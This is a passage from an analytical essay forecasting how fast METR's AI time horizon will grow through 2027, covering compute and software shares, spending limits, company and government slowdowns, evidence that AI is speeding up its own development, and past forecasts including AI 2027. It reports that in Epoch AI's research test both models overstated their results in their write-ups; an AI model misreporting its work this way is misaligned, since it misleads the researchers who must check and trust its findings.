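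A doubling time of 4.3 months means 2.8 doublings a year. If software accounts for 46% of that growth, it contributes 1.3 doublings and compute contributes 1.5. If compute's contribution halves and software progress continues at the same rate, about 2.0 doublings a year remain, and the doubling time becomes 5.9 months. Across the range for the software share, the new doubling time would be between 5.0 and 6.6 months.

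This calculation assumes that software progress doesn't need growing compute, which Whitfill and colleagues reject. If they are right, halving compute growth also slows software progress, and the horizon takes twice as long to double. The table shows the 50% horizon after a year under each assumption, starting from 40 hours, if the halving takes full effect at once.

| Doubling time before the slowdown | No slowdown | Software progress continues | Software slows in proportion |
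|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 months | 277 hours | 5.9 months, 164 hours | 8.6 months, 105 hours |
| 3.6 months | 403 hours | 4.9 months, 216 hours | 7.2 months, 127 hours |

Another reason to doubt that software progress would continue unchanged is that many improvements help only large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word. In the example, the design improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. Research that Tadepalli cites suggests that such cases are typical. In the 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. Without larger training runs,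 the same ideas would have improved efficiency much less.

Over a single year, though, the outcome would probably fall between the last two columns. Methods that researchers have already found keep working when compute stops growing, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress takes months to adjust to a new rate of compute growth. If compute growth halved in the summer of 2027, only part of the resulting slowdown would show by December.

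### Whether algorithms now matter more

Kaplan gives software a larger role, writing in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A reply there points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more, because the claim covers only "most" of the models.

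The faster doubling time leads to the same conclusion. With *γ* at 0.454 and training compute still growing 4.5-fold a year, compute alone would double the horizon only about once a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months means 3.3 doublings a year, so other factors would have to account for the other 70%. That is within the 60% to 80% that *My picture of the present in AI* suggests for algorithmic progress in AI overall. If those other factors kept contributing at the same rate, halving the growth of compute would lengthen the doubling time only from 3.6 months to 4.2.

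The 70% is what remains after subtracting the effect of training compute, so it also includes the effect of longer answers and any gains from reinforcement learning beyond those explained by the compute it uses. The figure relies on a *γ* from two families of open models released before reinforcement learning became important.

Even if much of AI progress comes from better software, it still depends on compute, because developing that software takes experiments. The run that produces a finished model uses only a small part of a company's computing power. Whitfill and colleagues put it at a tenth of the compute OpenAI uses for research and development. Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His figures contradict the idea that progress needs ever larger training runs, but not the claim that it needs ever more experiments.

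### Money, chips and power

Money will probably limit the growth of compute eventually, but several forecasts put that after 2027. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending plans to project that its compute will keep growing at about the old rate until 2028. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, describes a forecast in which compute growth slows in 2029. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that this growth will become unaffordable after 2030.

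Chips give about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so spending has to grow about 3.5-fold a year for compute to grow 4.5-fold. A company that spent $10 billion on research compute in 2026 would need $35 billion in 2027, $120 billion in 2028 and more than $1.4 trillion in 2030. A company could conceivably pay for one more year of growth at this rate, but not four.

Chips and electricity are unlikely to prevent a training run of the size Kaplan describes. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, released in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second, so it would finish 10²⁶ operations in about a month. It would draw around 150 megawatts. A run ten times larger would need a million H100s, or fewer chips of a newer type, for a month. A million H100s would draw about 1.5 gigawatts, somewhat more than a large nuclear reactor produces.

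The total supply of chips is a more serious constraint than the number needed for any single run, because chips that are serving customers can't also run experiments. OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per researcher who runs them reached a record in August 2026, and that its available compute had grown significantly since 2025. There was no sign of a shortage severe enough to stop research.

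Construction times make a sudden stop even less likely. Researchers at Epoch AI argued in 2025 that increasing lead times will slow compute growth. But because of those lead times, most of the capacity for 2027 was already on order or under construction in late 2026. If investment collapsed during 2027, companies would cancel later projects first, and the existing chips would keep running. The collapse could slow growth sooner if companies had to move chips from research to paying customers to cover their costs.

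### How much more a longer run can buy

Spending more on each task is the quickest way to raise a model's performance, but the gains can't continue indefinitely. *METR Time Horizons* mentions an argument by Toby Ord that such spending has been the main cause of recent progress. If he is right, growth should slow to its earlier pace once a run costs about as much as paying a person to do the same task.

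Spending on each AI run still has a good deal of room to grow. METR pays the people it times on its tasks $50 to $100 an hour before bonuses, so a forty-hour task costs $2,000 to $4,000 in wages. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest cyber range cost $168, so spending per run could rise 12- to 24-fold before it reached the wages for a week's work. If it rose tenfold a year, that would take 13 to 17 months, and falling prices and longer tasks would both extend the period.

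In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use was spending more than $600 a day on agents, at customer prices, and the top tenth were spending more than $7,000. The heaviest users' agents already cost more than most salaries, so further gains for these users have to come from better models or lower prices.

### The one-time boost

Growth could also slow before money runs short. METR wrote in its original study, which the AI Futures Project quotes, that training models to act as agents might have given "a one-time boost from picking low-hanging fruit", after which growth would slow. But METR thought it more likely that such training would speed up growth.

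*METR Time Horizons* described in early 2026 how this growth could slow. Reinforcement learning at first used a tiny part of a company's compute, so the company could increase that part much faster than the total. This is no longer possible once reinforcement learning takes a large share. Suppose its share of training compute rises from 1% to 50% over two years, while the total grows 4.5-fold a year. The compute for reinforcement learning then grows about 32-fold a year, or five doublings. Afterwards it can grow only as fast as the total, which doubles just over twice a year. The models keep their earlier gains, but the extra growth that came from increasing reinforcement learning's share ends.

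The essay's best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 and return to the seven-month doubling time in 2027. METR's November 2026 estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time is evidence against a slowdown in 2026. Kinniment and colleagues also judged that capabilities "are improving rapidly", and Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic and can see its unreleased models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been "advancing drastically fast" since about the summer.

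But the test could miss a recent slowdown, because METR fits the trend to many models and a change among the newest shifts it slowly. If the doubling time had returned to seven months in February 2026, the frontier would have grown from 12 hours to about 31 by November, not far below the 40 hours that METR reported. Growth may already have slowed, but the February figure is too uncertain for this comparison to show whether it has.

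Readers of the essay also noticed that the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was on the trend line of earlier models. One of them thought reinforcement learning had caused a burst of growth that ended with o3, in April 2025. But the 80% horizon depends on the shape of the fitted curve, and METR's corrections changed it by almost a factor of two.

The boost from reinforcement learning may have faded while improvements in pretraining took its place. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before, although the capability indices did not speed up to match. METR's tentative explanation is that OpenAI's models gained less from long answers in 2026 and more from better prediction. This fits the argument that reinforcement learning gave a one-time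 boost, but that argument would still be wrong about the overall trend, because pretraining improved just as reinforcement learning slowed. Growth can therefore continue after one source of it ends, though the timing may not be as lucky again.

### The supply of training tasks

Reinforcement learning is slower on long tasks, and more money only partly solves this. The AI Futures Project, drawing on a 2020 report by Cotra, explains that training has to establish whether a small change to the model made it better or worse, which takes longer when the result of an action appears only hours later. A company can have a model predict the next word billions of times, but having it play a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours of play.

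On AISI's cyber range, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens and ended in a single pass or fail. A million such attempts would cost $168 million at customer prices. If tasks became ten times longer and the cost of each attempt rose in proportion, a million attempts would cost almost $1.7 billion. People would also have to design the tasks and write programs to score them.

Developers can avoid part of this cost by rewarding partial progress, or by training on shorter tasks and relying on the skills carrying over. The AI Futures Project thinks that people finish long projects by using general skills such as planning, organisation and memory, and that AI might need few new skills once it has these. In that case the horizon could grow faster as it gets longer.

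AI companies publish little about their stock of training tasks, so this limit is the hardest to test from outside. The supply seems to have kept up so far, since the horizon rose from one hour in February 2025 to forty in November 2026. Still, among the technical limits, a shortage of long tasks with reliable scores could plausibly take effect within the year, whereas forecasts put the financial limit later. The shortage would probably appear first in work that a program can't score, where the models are already weaker.

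### Companies that slow down on purpose

A security incident has already interrupted training at OpenAI. On 20 July 2026, the company shut down the service in which its models do their training tasks, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Most of the Astra-class experiments it ran until 6 August tested the new safeguards.

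On 7 August, OpenAI further restricted work on Astra after seeing early evidence of its cyber abilities. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. Astra-class models had therefore been using about a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that researchers had moved part of their work to models without the restrictions.

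The pause had little visible effect on the public frontier. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra around the start of September (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). At a doubling time of 3.6 months, even a two-week delay to all progress would have made the time horizon only about 8% shorter, a difference much too small for METR to detect.

Anthropic's delay is longer, at least six weeks. It moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work that advances the frontier to projects such as alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026)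 quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

If all progress stopped for six weeks, a horizon that would have reached 403 hours would reach 309. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Losing two to three days would shorten the horizon by 1% to 2%.

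The gap between six weeks and three days is understandable because Amodei's argument is about what Anthropic loses in six weeks, while the AI Futures Project estimates what the world gains. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research and can keep improving the models it has already pretrained. Its competitors have not stopped, and the frontier depends on whichever company has the best model.

Transferring staff could matter more than the delay because it may last longer. In the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes researchers, human work has about twice the weight of experimental compute in algorithmic progress. The effect depends on how many people remain and how long the others are away.

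After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. Häggström (2026) considers this wait absurdly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour near a cliff in fog. The waits would total 12 weeks over six generations of models, and researchers could still use the previous model during each wait.

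Larger slowdowns are possible if several companies act together. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects voluntary slowdowns to become common and thinks that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit AI progress. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on shared limits, based on pretraining loss and other measures, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

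Kaplan welcomes shared measures but thinks limits on loss would miss gains from reinforcement learning. He expects companies under such a limit to shift their effort there, which could be more dangerous. OpenAI's researchers made a similar shift within a week in August by moving compute to models without restrictions. A limit that covers only one input or one model is therefore unlikely to cause a stall.

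### Government action

A government could impose a slowdown on all competing developers within its territory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and rules on the pace of frontier development. He describes it as an early outline and rejects a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Such a law would have to pass and take effect within months to affect models before December 2027.

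Lifland wants governments to go further by pausing AI development as soon as possible and reaching an international agreement that includes China. He thinks making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than America's lead. Such an agreement could stop the trend, but only if the countries could enforce it.

Kaplan's figures make enforcement harder. Many proposals rely on monitoring the largest computing clusters, and backslashN worries that a frontier model needing fewer than 10²⁶ operations could be trained on a cluster too small for monitors to notice. Developers outside an agreement would still need the algorithms and enough compute for experiments, so they would need more than the low figure for finished models suggests.

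### A stall in public models only

The public trend could flatten while progress inside the companies continues. METR's November update tested public models, and Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, according to Amodei's November essay. If companies held back their best models for six months while internal progress continued at a doubling time of 3.6 months, internal models might reach a horizon of 403 hours when the best public model was at 127, a gap of about 3.2 times. Anyone who saw only the public figures would conclude that the doubling time had risen to 7.2 months, which the proportional rule also predicts if compute growth halves.

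Outsiders would struggle to tell these explanations apart. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had unusually close access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their compute, which would help show whether a pause had reduced research or only moved it.

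A stall inside the companies could also stay hidden for a while. Anthropic's delay affects a model that nobody outside the company can use yet, and the company can release models it has already trained in the meantime. Public results from early 2027 will therefore show little of the delay's effect.

Public models matter most for the production of code. If a company withholds a model, its own engineers may still benefit, but other programmers have to keep using older ones.

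## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

When a company withholds a model from the public, its own researchers still use it to write code, run experiments and monitor training runs. The results go into the next model, which can do more of this work. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when each model speeds up the development of its successor.

Such a loop could make up for slower growth in compute. Software accounts for 46% of the growth in the time horizon by Tadepalli's central estimate, and may account for up to 70% based on the figures for 2026. At those shares, software progress would need to be only 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast to offset a halving of compute growth, provided that it doesn't need the missing compute for experiments.

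The feedback loop could also make the horizon grow faster than exponentially, but only if the doubling time keeps shrinking. If AI help made all progress twice as fast, the horizon would double every 1.8 months instead of every 3.6, and growth would still be exponential. If instead each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon would reach about 580 hours in a year, compared with 403 at a constant doubling time. The difference is modest because fewer than four doublings fit into the year. But the shrinking intervals add up to only 36 months, so the formula gives an infinite horizon after three years, and something would have to slow the growth before then.

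### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from an assessment METR published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models itself.

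The public part of the case relies on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

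Most of the team estimated that the overall rate is about twice what it was before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and only for well-specified tasks. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. If so, faster software progress must explain all of it. Software accounted for only 46% to 70% of earlier growth, so it would have to improve 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast as before to double the overall rate.

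METR's estimate of AI's contribution is much less certain. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, which would mean that without AI, Anthropic would progress at about 1.2 times the old rate. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and another preferred a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

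The redactions cover most of METR's most informative evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that such details could help other developers go faster. Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend, but they must trust METR on much of the evidence about what caused it. METR also warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

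Anthropic's own estimates support this. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below 2x, and METR calculated 1.97x from one of its leading indicators.

A factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concludes from the assessment that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, finding it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed their early warning threshold.

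The time horizon shows a smaller speed-up than the AECI does. dprkay puts the new AECI trend at about 29 points a year. On the ECI, each doubling of the horizon went with a gain of 3.7 points. If the same were true of the AECI, Anthropic's horizon would double about every six and a half weeks, or six times between February and November 2026. The longest horizon among public models rose from 12 hours to 40, which is less than two doublings, and less than three even from the low end of February's interval. The AECI may exaggerate the recent gain, or a point may now correspond to a smaller increase in the horizon. Some of the gain may also be in models that Anthropic has not released.

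### A bigger model or faster research

Anthropic's Mythos models scored well above their predecessors, and a single jump like that can look like an acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, cites leaked information that the model belongs to a new tier, larger than the Opus models. If Anthropic used more compute for it than its earlier trend implied, progress might return to a slower pace with later models.

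Scores for the unreleased models in METR's data kept rising steeply after Mythos, which does not fit a one-time jump at Mythos with the same rate of improvement before and after. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone would fit that explanation. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

dprkay's mixed version, a jump followed by a smaller change of slope, survives. The new slope is 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if it starts ten weeks after the first Mythos model, to give researchers time to make use of it. On this account, AI sped up Anthropic's research by less than METR thinks for much of 2026, and perhaps reached a factor of two only recently.

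The mixed version changes the explanation of the past more than the forecast. dprkay's slope for the Mythos models is 27 to 29 points a year, almost the same as the overall trend. The Opus models are rising faster, at nearly 35 points a year, but they can't keep that up without overtaking the larger Mythos models. They may be catching up because Anthropic can train them on Mythos output (distillation).

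Another objection is that the 80% METR credits to AI would be too high if Anthropic's doubling came from large-scale reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suggests. OpenAI doubled its pace in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have contributed much, so a company can double its pace without much help from AI. That doesn't show that Anthropic did so, and METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist could not. The cause matters for 2027 because a gain from reinforcement learning would leave the pace at its new level, while a gain from AI's own research could keep growing.

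### No speed-up at Google

By contrast, Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant speed-up in the company's own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

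At the end of November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account in an interview. He said recursive self-improvement, in the loose sense of AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026), a Chinese article on the interview, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis had declared in August that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab. Kavukcuoglu therefore had an obvious interest in saying that the lab had recovered.

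The two statements can both be true. AI may do useful work at Google while other things slow down, or its effect may have come too late for the October figures. A speed-up of 10% or 20% would also be hard to see in any capability index. Still, the October finding deserves more weight because it comes from a measured trend, and the interview gave no comparable measurement. That finding and METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which included other developers' models, suggest that the frontier as a whole has sped up less than Anthropic has.

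### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the best way to follow AI progress is to track how well models predict text after pretraining. The measure is the loss, the average of

−ln(probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next)

over a sample of text that the model has not seen. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens, and its loss is 0.69.

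Cotra and Denain's finding that OpenAI's loss is now falling seven times as fast comes from two fitted lines. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year on the line up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year on the line since. The typical probability that a model assigns to the right token rises by about 2% a year at the old rate and about 17% a year at the new one. By these fitted lines, OpenAI's pretraining improved more in the nine months after February 2026 than in the three years before it.

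Losses were unusually flat in the early years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they are almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between those models therefore came from later stages of training, and pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison, and that the sample of unseen code is small. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement.

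The flat stretch also suggests an ordinary explanation for the break. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. The first model after the fix, known internally as Spud, appeared around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply its backlog of ideas and the compute it had not yet used for pretraining in quick succession. If so, the average over the whole four years is a better guide to the underlying pace than either slope. That average is just under 0.05 a year, a third of the recent rate.

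The dates support gw. Most of the research behind a model that appeared in March 2026 must have taken place in 2025. Even in March 2026, OpenAI's agents finished only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, so AI can hardly have caused the break. AI may have contributed to the gains later in the year, but its contribution can't be separated from the backlog's in the loss data. If most of the gain came from the backlog, pretraining progress should slow again once OpenAI has used it up.

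### Tests of AI as a researcher

Experiments that give a model a research problem and judge the answer avoid some of these difficulties. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

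Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave the agents two questions from human researchers' unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both results.

One training method and two projects are a small sample, and GPT-6 Astra has since overtaken the models that failed Epoch AI's test. Still, in all these failures the agents could program and run experiments but fell short on choosing what to try and judging what they had found. Researchers also have to spend time finding out which results are overstated.

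These results are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, because AI can help people do research without inventing anything itself. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff described early signs that this might change.

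### What limits the gain when coding is nearly free

The closer a measure is to the daily work of programming, the larger the speed-up it shows.

| Measure at Anthropic in 2026 | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Staff's own estimate of their speed with the best internal model | about 12 times |
| Lines of code per engineer per day | 8 times |
| Reported gain in productivity with Mythos Preview | 4 times |
| Improvement of the models, as METR estimates it | about 2 times |

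The first figure comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that the third figure, taken literally, would require AI to be as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, and it considers this very unlikely.

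Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up coding would not apply to research as a whole. Suppose an experiment takes two days to program, five days to run and one day to interpret. If an agent does the programming in minutes, the experiment takes about six days instead of eight, so results arrive only a third faster. A researcher can run several experiments at once, but they compete for the same chips. OpenAI expects its overall progress to lag behind its measures of research activity because research has many potential bottlenecks.

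Coding agents also run on chips. Udinmwen reports that by November 2026, the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers were each using $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Over 250 working days, that is almost $6 million per person. If these are customer prices, the cost to OpenAI is lower, but its spending on agents can't keep doubling every few months without taking compute from experiments.

Tadepalli's model of AI research shows how human judgment limits the gain. It divides research into many tasks, of which AI can do a share *α* and people have to do the rest. The tasks complement each other, so more work on one makes up only partly for too little work on another. However much AI labour a company has, its research output can't exceed

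(1 − *α*)^(−1/(1 − *σ*))

times what its researchers would produce alone. Here *σ* measures how easily one task can stand in for another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is about six times the output of the researchers alone. At 26%, the share of its AI research and development work that Anthropic said Claude led in August, it is 2.2 times. That share is only a rough stand-in for *α*, but it shows why a company whose agents program very well may still advance only about twice as fast.

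The ceiling rises steeply as AI takes over more tasks, and it exceeds 300 times when AI does 90% of them. But a company would need an enormous amount of AI labour to get near it, and with a fixed number of chips, that labour can come only from more efficient models. Tadepalli therefore finds that, without more compute or more researchers, progress can keep accelerating only if both the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of research it does per unit of compute grow fast enough. His model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so the real limits may be tighter.

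Each condition depends on a rate of return. Progress speeds up if doubling all research effort so far more than doubles the efficiency of AI researchers, because each improvement then brings the next one sooner, and it slows if efficiency less than doubles. Tadepalli estimates this return at 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The return on the range of tasks is higher, at 3.45, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations that varied all the inputs.

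*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. For example, if each equal step of progress doubles the speed of research and the next step takes six months, the one after takes three months, the third takes six weeks, and all later steps fit into the same year.

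Tadepalli's central estimate implies much weaker compounding. With a return of 1.07, doubling all research effort to date would eventually raise the growth rate by only about 5%. At the top of the interval, the same doubling would nearly triple the growth rate. The formula describes the long run, so progress could still speed up more sharply for a while as AI takes over new tasks.

The measured trend already includes part of the speed-up from AI's help, because the models that METR tested in November came from companies that use AI in their research. A forecast for the year to December 2027 that started from a doubling time of 3.6 months and then doubled the pace to allow for AI's help would count that part twice. If the pace rose further, climbing steadily to one and a half times today's by the end of that year, the 50% horizon would grow from 40 hours to about 720, compared with 403 at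 a constant pace.

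## What do forecasters expect, and how good have they been?

Several people made forecasts of the 2026 time horizon that we can now compare with METR's measurements. Most expected less than the 40 hours METR reported in November. One forecaster revised her figure during the year, and the new one was far too high.

### Forecasts for 2026

Cotra published her forecast in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. At the time, the longest horizon METR had reported was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a little in case growth had sped up.

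Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative. She guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it. Besides that one noisy measurement, she had evidence from agents that had written a C compiler and ported a large game, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Unless METR reports a much longer horizon in December, her January median was too low by a factor of 1.7 and her March guess was too high by a factor of at least 2.5.

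Ryan Greenblatt's forecast in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) was also too low. He suspected a one-time gain from o3 and expected the horizon to double every 170 days for the next two years, which would bring two-week tasks around the start of 2028. At the start of 2025, he had thought that reinforcement learning on a much larger scale might bring an eight-hour horizon by August. Growth was about 50% faster than the historical rate, but without a very large jump.

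The table compares these forecasts with simple extrapolations. The extrapolations and Greenblatt's figure are for 20 November 2026, and Cotra's forecasts are for the end of December.

| Forecast | Starting point | 50% horizon in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 8 h |
| Doubling every 4 months | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 37 h |
| Redwood Research, August 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 16 to 24 h |
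| Doubling every 4.3 months | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 36 h |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 24 h |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | over 100 h |

Greenblatt's range depends on whether GPT-5's starting time horizon is the 2 hours 17 minutes METR first measured or the 3 hours 34 minutes METR measured with the January suite.

Extrapolating the recent trend came closest. Greenblatt and Cotra both chose a rate between the recent trend and the slower long-run one, which would have been sensible if the speed-up had been partly noise. Using the recent trend also takes judgment, because METR's first, tentative estimate of it, a doubling every three to five months, would have given anything from 18 to 125 hours. The 40-hour figure could be wrong by a factor of two, so the 8 hours extrapolated from the seven-month trend is a clear miss, but Cotra's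 24 hours is not.

A prediction market also did well. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026* lets people bet play money on the doubling time METR's data will show at the end of the year. In March 2026 the prices implied a median of about 3.9 months and only a 5% chance of more than seven months. The median was close to METR's later figure of 3.6 months.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more cautious forecasts from a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record in forecasting contests) expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes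 for Claude Mythos Preview.

### AI 2027 and its critics

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known forecast of faster-than-exponential growth. Its scenario goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

A timelines model supporting the scenario estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extended the trend in METR's 80% horizon to the level such a coder would need. One forecaster put that level at a month and a half and another at ten years. They gave similar weight to exponential growth and to growth in which each doubling takes less time than the last, then added a speed-up from AI's help with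 research.

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a long critique of the model. Many curves rise faster than an exponential, and the data were not enough to choose between them. Two fitted the data closely, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. The model also started every simulation from a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, despite METR's wide error bars, and had barely been checked against past data. titotal concluded that nobody should base important decisions on the model.

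The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, including a bug that had made the median nine months earlier. After all the corrections, some from another critic, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability that it would arrive by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

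They still defended the steepening curve, arguing that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which exponential growth can't reach in a finite time. They also argued that long tasks share general skills, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than going from one minute to two.

Even if the argument from infinite horizons is correct, the horizon could double at a constant rate for many more years before the curve starts to steepen, so the argument matters little for a one-year forecast. The argument from shared skills could matter sooner, but METR's January suite has no tasks long enough to test it.

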